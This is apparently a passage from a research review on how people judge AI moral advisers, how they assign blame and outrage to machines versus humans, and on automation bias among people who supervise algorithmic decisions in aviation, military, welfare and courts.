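An adviser's moral verdict is evidence about its values. If someone thinks it wrong to smother a baby to save five people and an adviser recommends it, she can reasonably rely less on that adviser in other life-and-death decisions. A utilitarian can reasonably do the same with an adviser that refuses to recommend it. Myers and Everett's participants penalised human and AI advisers similarly for utilitarian advice, so this part of their distrust doesn't look like prejudice against machines.

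An AI's moral view is weaker evidence about its other judgments than about its moral values. An AI that recommends diverting the gas may still be right about where the gas will go. Participants in Study 2 were less willing to trust utilitarian advisers "on other issues", but the question didn't distinguish moral issues from factual ones. People who stop believing an adviser's forecasts because they dislike its ethics are making a mistake unless they have some reason to think its values distort the forecasts.

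Someone who agrees with an adviser's verdict has less reason to distrust the adviser, but may still have some. She might think that smothering the baby is the lesser evil but still worry about an adviser who reached that answer just by counting lives. This would fit the finding that people distrust a utilitarian less if he found the decision hard. When an AI says that a decision was hard, however, this is poor evidence that the AI found it hard, because a developer can make a chatbot say so about every decision.

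A single verdict also reveals less about a language model whose answers change with the wording of the question. Suppose a friend is equally likely to be a utilitarian or a deontologist, and would give his theory's verdict in 95% of cases like the footbridge. If he recommends the push, the chance that he is a utilitarian rises from 50% to 95%. Now suppose a model is equally likely to lean towards either theory, but gives the matching verdict in only 65% of wordings. The same recommendation raises the chance that it leans towards utilitarianism to only 65%. If the model recommended the push in nine of ten wordings, the chance would be over 99%, assuming each wording was an independent test.

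The real figures for any model are unknown, but the models in the studies described earlier changed their moral answers when the question was reworded or included irrelevant emotional detail. A user who rejects a model after one utilitarian answer may therefore be rejecting it for a view it wouldn't express if she asked again. A user who trusts it after one answer she likes can make the same mistake.

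People do respond to inconsistency when they can see it. In Study 3b, participants least trusted the adviser whose verdict depended on the killer's sex. They most trusted the one that always refused to kill, although they agreed about equally with the one that considered the number of lives. They seem to have valued a firm refusal to kill in addition to getting the verdicts they wanted. But they could compare each adviser's answers to three versions of the case side by side, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about her own problem usually sees its answer to only one version.

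## Attributing intent and blame to machines

When someone does harm, people ask why, and their answer affects what they expect that person to do next. Suppose a manager keeps rejecting qualified women for jobs. A colleague who concludes that he dislikes women will probably also expect him to pay them less, so she will trust him less and blame him more for the rejections. If a computer program rejects the same women, the harm to them is the same, but the colleague may conclude that the program was only following its data. She may then feel less angry and expect less trouble from it in future.

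People who attribute too little intent to a machine can mistake a pattern of harm for a technical fault. Attributing too much can also mislead them, as when a user trusts a chatbot because she thinks it cares about her.

People form these expectations even without seeing a machine decide anything. *The computer judge* found that participants in two experiments, with 551 people in total, expected a computer judge to be more likely to convict than a human one. This result should be treated with some caution because the data did not support the study's main hypotheses, which were about how each judge would weigh different kinds of evidence.

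### Judging machines by outcomes

In their 2021 book *How Humans Judge Machines*, César Hidalgo and colleagues compared how Americans reacted to the same acts by humans and by machines. The book drew on more than 80 randomised experiments, according to *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022). Hidalgo sums up the results in the rule that "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes."

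Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* describes the statistical model behind this rule. Participants judged machines almost entirely by how much harm they thought the machines had done, but judged humans by the harm multiplied by how intentional it seemed.

Suppose, in a made-up example, that an act causes 8 units of harm. People condemn a machine at half the harm, which is 4. They condemn a human at the harm multiplied by an intention score between 0 and 1. A person who clearly meant to do it scores 0.9 and gets 7.2, while a person who did it by accident scores 0.1 and gets 0.8. People would therefore condemn the machine more than the human who had an accident but less than the one who acted deliberately.

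The experiments found that people judge machines more harshly in some cases and humans more harshly in others. In *Trusting machines versus humans*, Hidalgo (2021) reports that people tend to see a physically harmful act as more harmful if a machine does it, but rate human biases as slightly more harmful and less moral than a machine's. In City Journal's *Man Judging Machine*, he says that people tend to see a human act as either fully intentional or completely excusable, so they can be very forgiving when a person's act seems accidental.

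The rule may also help explain the results of a 2015 study by Malle and colleagues, in which participants judged responses to a runaway mine train. They blamed a human more for diverting the train towards one miner than for letting four die, but they blamed a robot more for doing nothing. A human who knowingly sends the train towards a miner may seem to intend to kill him. If people judge the robot only by the outcome, doing nothing is worse because three more miners die.

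But people don't seem to use a separate moral system for machines. According to Malle and Scheutz, about 30% of participants in the earlier studies rejected the idea that a machine could be a moral agent. Most of the others gave the same kinds of reasons for their judgements of humans and machines, such as the number of deaths and whether the agent had a choice. The difference in blame also didn't appear consistently in later experiments, so Hidalgo's rule describes a tendency with many exceptions.

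### Less outrage when an algorithm discriminates

Amazon once developed an algorithm to screen job applicants. It marked down résumés that contained phrases such as "women's chess club captain" or the names of women's colleges. Amazon scrapped the algorithm and said it had never used it. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies based on this case.

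Participants in most of the studies read about AeonTech, a fictional company that hired almost no women as software engineers. Either an algorithm or a human resources specialist had screened the applications and systematically given women lower ratings than men. In Study 2, which analysed answers from 770 people, outrage at the discrimination averaged 73.4 out of 100 for the specialist and 61.1 for the algorithm. Participants' ratings of how prejudiced the screener was, for example whether it disliked women, averaged 74.7 for the specialist and 59.4 for the algorithm.

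The difference in perceived prejudice could account for the whole difference in outrage. Among people who read about the same screener, outrage rose by about 0.85 points for each point of perceived prejudice. Multiplying this by the 15.3-point gap in prejudice gives 13 points, slightly more than the actual 12.3-point gap in outrage. As with Bigman and Gray's mediation analyses, this evidence is only correlational.

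Study 6 provides better evidence about causes because it varied the apparent prejudice. Some participants read that the algorithm came from a company run by men and known for its hostility to women. Others read that it came from a company run by women that paid both sexes equally. The rest read about a human or about an algorithm with no description of its programmers.

| Who discriminated | Perceived prejudice (1 to 7) | Outrage (1 to 7) |
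|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Algorithm from a sexist company | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Algorithm, programmers not described | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Algorithm from an egalitarian company | 3.79 | 4.96 |

An algorithm from a sexist company provoked as much outrage as a human did. All the algorithms did the same thing, so this result is hard to reconcile with the claim that people judge machines only by outcomes. However, Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that some of the participants' anger may have been about how the company treated its own staff.

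People probably do feel less outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a human does, but the size of the difference is uncertain. In Studies 2 and 6, the researchers added participants after the first sample showed no significant difference in outrage, which makes a false positive more likely. But they disclosed this and preregistered the additions, and five further studies found the same effect for discrimination by sex, race or age. The largest of these, with 1,503 people in the United Kingdom, found a fairly small difference (d = 0.26). In that sample, the reduction in outrage was clear among men but only borderline among women, the group the algorithm had harmed.

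In a study of 155 Norwegian technology workers, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap between their outrage at the human and their outrage at the algorithm.

The belief that machines lack prejudice can also increase trust before anything has gone wrong. Bonnefon and colleagues report that the groups that feel most at risk from biased human decisions may be the least averse to letting machines decide. A black patient who has met prejudiced doctors may reasonably want to try an algorithm instead. But an algorithm can treat black patients worse without any hostility toward them, so whether her trust is warranted depends on how it actually treats them.

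### How a harmful system could stay in use

Moral outrage leads people to punish wrongdoers, join protests and boycott companies. If discrimination by an algorithm causes less outrage than discrimination by a human, the company may feel less pressure to replace the algorithm. People may also take longer to notice the problem, because participants in Study 1 thought the algorithm was more objective than the human and its ratings less discriminatory.

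In Study 2, outrage was about a sixth lower for the algorithm than for a person, even though an algorithm can do far more harm because it can handle many more cases. Suppose a specialist screens 1,000 applications a year and wrongly rejects 5% of them because the applicants are women. A program with the same error rate that screens 100,000 applications would wrongly reject 5,000 women instead of 50.

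Companies may also face less legal pressure when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. In Study 8, 225 men read that rejected applicants were suing AeonTech for intentional discrimination. They rated the company's liability at 66.6 out of 100 when a human had screened the applications and 49.1 when an algorithm had. The lower rating may be reasonable, because the claim required proof of intent and an algorithm's ratings of applicants may be weak evidence of it. It would be a problem if people also held the company less liable for claims that don't require intent, but the study didn't test this.

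Other results suggest that people would still blame a company that used an algorithm. In Study 3, participants rated their outrage at AeonTech before and after they learned of the discrimination. Outrage rose less when the company used an algorithm (from 23.6 to 64.5) than when it used a human (from 11.4 to 60.2). But it started higher, because people disliked the use of an algorithm, and the final levels did not differ significantly. The Norwegian workers were also about as likely to want the company to apologise, audit its hiring and discard the algorithm as to want the equivalent steps when a human had discriminated.

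Reduced outrage could plausibly keep harmful systems in use, but this is unproven because none of the studies followed a real company after a scandal. In Study 4, participants also gave companies less credit when an algorithm rather than a human had improved gender equality. A company that cares about its reputation might therefore have less incentive to make its algorithms fair.

### Crediting a machine with a mind

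Designers can also make people see more mind in a machine than its behaviour justifies. *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) tested this with 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove a normal car. A second used a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features. A third used the same automated car, but it had a name (Iris) and a female gender, and a recorded human voice explained its features.

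After the first drive, participants rated how smart the car was and how well it could plan a route, anticipate events and feel what was happening around it. These ratings were higher for Iris than for the same car without a name. During the second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit the car in a crash that was almost impossible to avoid. The researchers measured how much each participant's heart rate rose, and 42 students watched videos of the participants and rated how startled they looked.

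Iris's passengers stayed calmer than those in the unnamed automated car (d = 0.68). The researchers treated this as behavioural trust, but staying calm in a crash is different from choosing to rely on a car, and a pleasant voice may simply be relaxing. The two groups' questionnaire ratings of trust in the car didn't differ significantly, but overall trust, which combined the questionnaire with the physical reactions, was significantly higher for Iris (d = 0.48).

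The name and voice did not improve the car's driving, so any extra trust they produced was unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense. People did not necessarily trust the car too much, because they may have trusted the unnamed car too little. But a carmaker could use the same method to increase trust in a dangerous car. In Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, Epley says that a grant from General Motors supported the research and that carmakers wanted to know whether people would trust such vehicles.

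Participants also blamed Iris, its designers and its manufacturer less for the crash than they blamed the unnamed automated car and its makers (d = 0.44). People usually hold someone who can think more responsible than someone who cannot, but Waytz and colleagues argue that people who consider a driver competent are also more likely to see that the other driver was at fault. The researchers expect humanlike cues to increase the credit a car gets for avoiding a crash, but they couldn't test this because they had designed the crash to be unavoidable. They also didn't test how people would react if Iris had caused the crash.

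In Study 7 by Bigman and colleagues, participants read about a hiring algorithm that caused harm. Some were told that it developed tastes and formed opinions "just like a human", and others that it was a tool that performed calculations. The humanlike description raised perceived prejudice from 46.4 to 59.8 out of 100, but outrage was almost identical in the two groups (51.8 and 52.1). The researchers suggest that humanlike qualities also make people more forgiving, and that this offset the effect of seeing more prejudice. If so, a company could make its product seem more human without attracting more anger when the product does harm.

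Besides having a name and a voice, chatbots can tell users that they understand and care. In Zhang and Zhao's 2026 experiment, a warm tone tended to increase trust when the possible harm was less serious. But in Li and colleagues' 2025 meta-analysis, people were less willing to accept humanlike AI. Perhaps people dislike the idea of a humanlike machine but respond well to one that has just spoken kindly to them. There is too little evidence to be sure.

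Users who believe that a chatbot cares about them may expect it to warn them about bad decisions, as a caring friend usually would even if the warning was unwelcome. They may then take its silence as a sign that a plan is sound. But developers can train a chatbot to express concern without making it reliable at noticing danger, so its kind words are poor evidence that it would warn them.

### Sharing blame between a driver and a car

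A harmful decision often involves both a person and a machine. Awad and Levine (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, studied how people assign blame in such cases, using stories in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The main driver steered, while the standby driver watched and could take over. Either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and, in the first three studies, how much each had caused the death. When a driver was a machine, they rated either the car or the company that made it.

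In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed the driver who made the mistake, with little difference between human and machine. In other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the standby driver failed to intervene, so both made a mistake. In these cases, participants consistently blamed the human more than the machine.

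| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the human (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description of an avoidable death | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short description of an avoidable death | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the United States | Realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

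The machine also received less blame when it shared control with a human than when it controlled the car alone. In Study 2, its average blame rating was 75.6 when the car was fully automated, 59.5 when the machine drove with a human on standby, and 48.5 when a human drove with the machine on standby. This drop could be reasonable, since a human who might have prevented the death bears some responsibility for it. It's harder to justify blaming the human more than the machine when both failed to avoid the pedestrian.

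Awad and Levine warn that juries might excuse carmakers and so reduce the pressure on them to build safer cars. They point out that, before the 1960s, manufacturers largely escaped liability for injuries to people inside a car because the law blamed crashes on drivers. Manufacturers had to improve their designs only after new laws required cars to protect their occupants. However, people in the representative sample gave machines an average of about 66 points of blame, only slightly less than they gave humans, so most of the public may not be inclined to excuse carmakers.

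In the experiments that Bonnefon and colleagues reviewed, people usually blamed the machine more when a human and a machine caused similar crashes separately. They say it isn't clear why people blame the human more when the two fail together, or whether this also happens outside driving. Awad and Levine mention research showing that people find a voluntary act a better explanation of an event than a physical cause. If a human is present, people may see the human's failure as a choice and the machine's as part of the circumstances. That would fit Hidalgo's rule, but these studies didn't measure how much intention participants saw in either driver.

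### The nearest human

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. Neither the car nor the safety driver, whose job was to monitor it, braked in time. Prosecutors cleared Uber of criminal liability, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses this crash to introduce a wider problem, in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. This protects the reputation of the technology and its builders, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of an impact to protect the people inside.

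Her most detailed example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. While trying to clear a blocked pipe, maintenance workers accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. A backup supply failed because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. The operators thought there was too much water, so they switched off the remaining emergency pumps.

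News reports focused on the operators' mistake, and a front-page *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. But the control room didn't show the operators how much cooling water there was. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the blocked equipment and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

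Elish argues that people judged the operators as if they had understood and controlled the whole system, though she doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse. A caseworker who has two minutes to approve each decision by a benefits program could be judged the same way. If the program wrongly cuts a disabled woman's care, the decision carries the name of a caseworker who may never have had the information to notice the mistake.

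Her cases show that this can happen, but not how often, because she chose famous accidents. Humans don't always absorb the blame. As the hiring studies show, people can also be too lenient when they see a machine's decision as nobody's fault, and some people may use AI to reduce their own blame. Judging the caseworker fairly would require knowing whether she had the time, information and authority to reject the program's decision.

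### What an accurate attribution would be

Bigman and colleagues describe several ways an algorithm can discriminate systematically without any prejudice of its own. A programmer might deliberately lower women's scores. An algorithm might learn to copy managers who favoured men. Or it might learn from company records that women left their jobs sooner, although they left because of how the company treated them.

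These causes justify different expectations and blame. In the first case, someone was prejudiced, but replacing that person without changing the program would not stop the harm. In the second, the algorithm could keep favouring men after the managers retired. In the third, deleting applicants' sex from the data may not help, because the algorithm can still use other facts that differ between men and women. People seem to have little idea which cause to expect. In a short survey of 183 people, participants agreed about equally that such an algorithm copied earlier decisions, that it followed its programmers' views, and that it made its own independent decisions.

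Attributing a human motive to an algorithm can also lead people to predict its decisions wrongly. An algorithm that penalises the word "women's" could reject a man who coached a women's football team, but not penalise a woman whose résumé doesn't contain the word. Someone who thinks the algorithm dislikes women might instead expect it to mark down every woman. An auditor could find the problem by comparing the algorithm's ratings of similar résumés, but not by looking for hostility, because there is none to find.

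Philosophers disagree about whether any AI has intentions. Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as though it had them. On this view, a chess program can literally want to protect its queen. A more advanced AI could have intentions in the same sense, including harmful ones, whether or not it feels anything. John Searle disagreed. He thought that a computer program has goals only because people interpret it that way, much as a map represents a city only because people read it as a map. Others who reject machine intentions think that having intentions requires consciousness or a living body.

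People who disagree about whether a chatbot literally has goals or cares about anyone can often use the same tests to predict its behaviour. If a chatbot seems to pursue a goal, a researcher can change the situation and see whether it finds another way to reach that goal. If it does, users should prepare for more such behaviour, even if they think "goal" is only a figure of speech. Someone who believes that a chatbot cares about her can check whether it warns people against harmful plans when they clearly want its approval.

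The dispute matters more for blame. As Bonnefon and colleagues point out, people's anger and punishments mean nothing to machines. When participants blame a machine, they may mean that its makers deserve punishment, or only that it caused the harm, as when people blame a forest fire for destroying homes. Awad and Levine couldn't tell which their participants meant. If AI systems have intentions, some systems may reasonably be called malicious, but this wouldn't excuse the people who built and used them.

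Being less angry at an algorithm than at a sexist manager can be reasonable, because a manager who despises women insults them as well as denying them jobs. Bigman and colleagues do not call the difference a bias. But people would be wrong to conclude that the algorithm needs correcting less urgently, or that nobody is to blame for it. A company that never compared its program's ratings of men and women may have been negligent even if nobody there intended to discriminate.

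## Automation bias in people who supervise moral decisions

A caseworker who approves each decision by an automated benefits program is supposed to catch its mistakes, and she can fail in two ways. She makes an error of commission if she acts on a wrong recommendation, such as by approving a cut to a disabled woman's care although the file shows that the woman's health has got worse. She makes an error of omission if she misses a problem because the program didn't point it out, such as a wrongful cut that it didn't flag for review. Both errors count as automation bias if she could have found the mistake in other evidence.

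Errors of omission are especially dangerous under supervision, because the machine's decision stands if the person does nothing. They are also harder to discover. An approved cut is recorded under the caseworker's name, but nobody may ever learn that the program failed to flag a case.

### Origins in aviation research

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared students who flew a simulator with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the ordinary instruments were always right. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that half of the 80 volunteers had the computer, and that they had a far lower response rate than those who had only the instruments. Volunteers with the computer missed events that it did not announce,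 and they followed its advice when the instruments contradicted it.

Professional pilots also make these errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for how they worked with the automation, but this didn't significantly affect their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful people to begin with. Pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that had not been there, so a supervisor's sincere claim that she checked a decision is weak evidence that she did.

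Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, describe several causes of automation bias. People save effort by accepting a recommendation instead of searching for evidence themselves. They may believe the machine has better judgement than they do. When several tasks compete for their attention, they also watch the automated one less. The caseworker might approve a wrongful cut because she didn't open the file, because she opened it but assumed the program knew better, or because she was answering the telephone. A supervisor who notices an error but lets it stand because she profits from it is not showing automation bias.

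*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) attributes people's acceptance of noticeably wrong AI recommendations to both their trust in AI and the effort it saves them. In one of its experiments, participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same errors when they later worked without it. A supervisor who learned her job from a biased system may therefore be bad at noticing its bias.

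A more accurate machine can be harder to supervise. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If a program is wrong once in 200 cases, a caseworker checks 199 sound decisions for each faulty one, and she may reasonably decide that her time is better spent on something else. That becomes a bias only if she ignores a warning sign, such as a doctor's letter that contradicts the program.

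Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object that the term "over-reliance" can misrepresent why people miss unflagged problems and lead to remedies that don't work. For example, a caseworker might read a whole file carefully, begin to doubt the decision, and then dismiss her doubt because the program raised no flag. Telling her to pay more attention wouldn't help, because she was already paying attention.

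### Simulated decisions to kill

Armed forces have killed people by mistake both when they relied on a machine and when they ignored one. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification of aircraft contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, say that an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings also contributed. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

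In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) simulated decisions about drone strikes. Participants visited 12 destinations with a drone. At each one, they saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. Beforehand, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike, so that they would take the task seriously.

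The robot could not analyse the images. The researchers had programmed it to disagree with the participant in half the trials, whether or not the participant was right. It introduced itself as fallible, and participants never learned which answers were correct.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students, in person | 423 Americans, online |
| First identification was correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
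| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final identification was correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed their decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot agreed, almost nobody changed their answer. When it disagreed, participants were more likely to change their answer if they had been unsure at first. They were less likely to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, which suggests they were reluctant to kill even in a simulation. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. Robots that talked with participants about their choices had slightly more influence than one that only displayed its verdict (about 68% of identifications reversed, compared with 65%).

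Holbrook and colleagues rightly call this overtrust, because the robot's opinion was worthless, but participants had little chance to discover that. If a participant were right in 72% of trials and a robot in 90%, and their mistakes were independent, they would agree in about eight of the 12 trials. The robot in the experiment agreed in six, a difference that few people would notice. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Given that belief, it was sensible to follow the robot, but they had no evidence for the belief.

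The experiment is also an imperfect test of automation bias. The symbol had disappeared by the time the robot spoke, so participants could check its opinion only against their memory. No group heard the same opinions from a human, so we can't tell whether people deferred to the robot because it was a machine or would have deferred to anyone who disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task did not resemble real military procedures and that future studies should include people with relevant expertise. Trained crews might defer less because they have better evidence, or more because they are under greater stress.

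The participants needed the robot's help with a factual question, which symbol they had seen. People may be less willing to defer on the moral question of whether to kill. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of AI advisers in military dilemmas, participants often questioned the machine's moral authority. None said they had followed it blindly, though people aren't always aware of what influenced them.

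### Whether knowing about AI helps

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as belonging to their own armed forces or an enemy's. Participants had ten seconds or less to answer, then heard the opinion of an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after the AI's advice about 20% of the time. The figure was 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, while those who know more also understand its limits.

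These percentages measure reliance, not mistakes, because they include changes from wrong answers to right ones.

To study mistakes directly, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier study who had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to its answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for practice scores and background in AI. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% against 4.6%), whereas the description made almost no difference to the public. The cadets' trust therefore responded to evidence of reliability, which is one of the checks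 described earlier.

Training may explain the difference, but cadets differ from other young people in many ways, and they took part in 2025, three years after the public did.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably far too high. If it were right, ignoring the AI would be a much more common error than following it wrongly. However, the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI only confirmed a participant's correct answer, so keeping that answer wasn't a rejection of the advice. If 702 people each completed five easy rounds and received AI advice in 45% of them, there would be about 1,580 easy rounds with advice, and the analysis includes 1,592.

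### Accepting advice that fits a stereotype

A supervisor may follow a machine in some cases and overrule it in others, depending on what she already believes. Suppose a program wrongly accuses 50 immigrant families and 50 other families of benefit fraud. If officials find the accusations against immigrants more believable, they might clear only 10 of the immigrant families but 30 of the others. That would leave 40 immigrant families and 20 other families falsely accused, even though the program wrongly accused the same number in each group.

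Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for automation bias in experiments in the Netherlands by giving participants the same prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants didn't follow the algorithm more than the expert. They also tested for what they call selective adherence, which is following predictions more readily when they match stereotypes about a group. Participants did this in one experiment, but again the source of the prediction made no significant difference.

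Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find the stereotype effect again when they tested civil servants. The test took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly by relying on a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the earlier result may also have been due to chance, or civil servants may generally be more careful than the public. So the evidence that officials accept advice selectively is weaker than the evidence that ordinary participants do.

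Some evidence comes from real courts in Virginia, which introduced a risk score for sentencing nonviolent offenders in the early 2000s. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that in the courts where the score seemed to influence judges most, white defendants with high scores were more likely to receive lenient sentences than black defendants with the same scores. Court records can't show why the judges made these decisions, and the judges may have known other relevant facts about the defendants. But if race influenced the decisions, human discretion made the system less fair.

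### Judges who overrule risk scores

Virginia's judges followed fewer than half of the risk score's recommendations to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. The score still had some effect, since defendants who scored just low enough to get this recommendation were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who scored just too high. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the score reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use it less over time.

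One reason was that judges disagreed with the score about young people. Young defendants are more likely to reoffend, so the score rated them as higher risks, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. It actually rose by about four. A judge who spares a 19-year-old may accept the forecast and still think he deserves less punishment, so we can't count her decision as a mistake just because he reoffends. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) similarly concludes from the Virginia results that a score based on reoffending can make it harder for a court to pursue its other aims.

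Ignoring the score may also have sent some people to prison for little gain in public safety. In the version of their study published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac reported that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people. In principle, judges could have achieved most of that reduction without the longer sentences by following the score for older low-risk defendants and making exceptions for young ones.

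A judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to have been right to overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, which recommends whether an arrested person should have to pay cash bail. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of roughly 1,900 cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases where it wasn't shown and about 25% where it was. In most of the cases where they differed, the assessment recommended cash bail and the judge didn't require it.

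To measure the judge's mistakes, the researchers had to solve a difficulty. A decision is a mistake if the judge releases someone without bail who then commits a crime, or demands bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Court records show how many mistakes of release there were, but not how many people faced bail needlessly. That number equals everyone who would have behaved well without bail, minus those who were released without bail and did behave well. The total who would have behaved well is unknown, but because chance decided which cases came with a recommendation, it should be about the same share of both groups. It therefore cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's:

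error rate with the score − error rate without it = (harmful releases − good releases) with the score − (harmful releases − good releases) without it

All the terms on the right are shares of the cases in each group, and court records contain them. The researchers found no significant difference, so the score did not help the judge make better decisions.

Always following the score would have produced significantly more mistakes than the judge made on missed court dates and new violent crimes, mostly because the score recommended bail for too many people who would have behaved well. A large language model also did worse than the judge. These results are based on counting a harmful release and needless bail as equally bad, which not everyone would accept.

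Other courts have also changed less than supporters of risk scores hoped. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) found that a score in a large Texas county reduced pretrial detention by 8.5%, but the effect didn't last beyond two months. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this research and concluded that scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions because judges often overrule them. Evidence is limited on when overruling a score makes decisions better or worse.

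The scores are only moderately accurate. One common measure is the chance that a score ranks a random person who goes on to offend above a random person who doesn't, where 50% is no better than guessing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report 64% to 73% for six pretrial tools. A judge who can see things the score leaves out, such as remorse, might improve on that, but she might also be swayed by irrelevant things, such as how tired she is.

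These findings conflict with the usual picture of automation bias, in which people passively accept a machine's advice. Judges have more experience than Holbrook and colleagues' participants, evidence of their own, and usually strong views about sentencing. Like parole boards, they have reason to fear a public outcry. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier research in which such social accountability reduced automation bias, while complex tasks and time pressure increased reliance on automated advice. A caseworker with two minutes per file may therefore behave more like the participants in the drone simulation than like a judge.

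### What European law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include some that public authorities use to assess benefit claims and some that help judges interpret the facts and the law, but the Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and overrule or stop it. They should also remain aware that they may tend to rely on it too much, which the article explicitly calls automation bias.

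According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as public benefits and justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Training people about automation bias may solve only part of the problem. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in *Automation Bias and Errors* that such training reduced errors of commission but not of omission. Perhaps people can learn to question a recommendation they are given but still don't know when to look for a problem that nobody has mentioned.

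Adding a second person didn't help in that study either, as two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to make both kinds of error. For some systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks may work better than a crew working together. If each person misses 40% of false matches for unrelated reasons, both will miss only 16%. But if both miss them because they trust the same machine, the second check will catch few of the false matches that the first one missed.

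### Whether people can provide the oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green says the vast majority of research suggests that people can't reliably protect the public from an algorithm's errors and biases, which these policies depend on them to do. He also argues that relying on human oversight gives governments a false sense of security. An agency may adopt a flawed algorithm because an official will check its decisions, and the companies and policymakers responsible for it then face less pressure when it does harm. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works.

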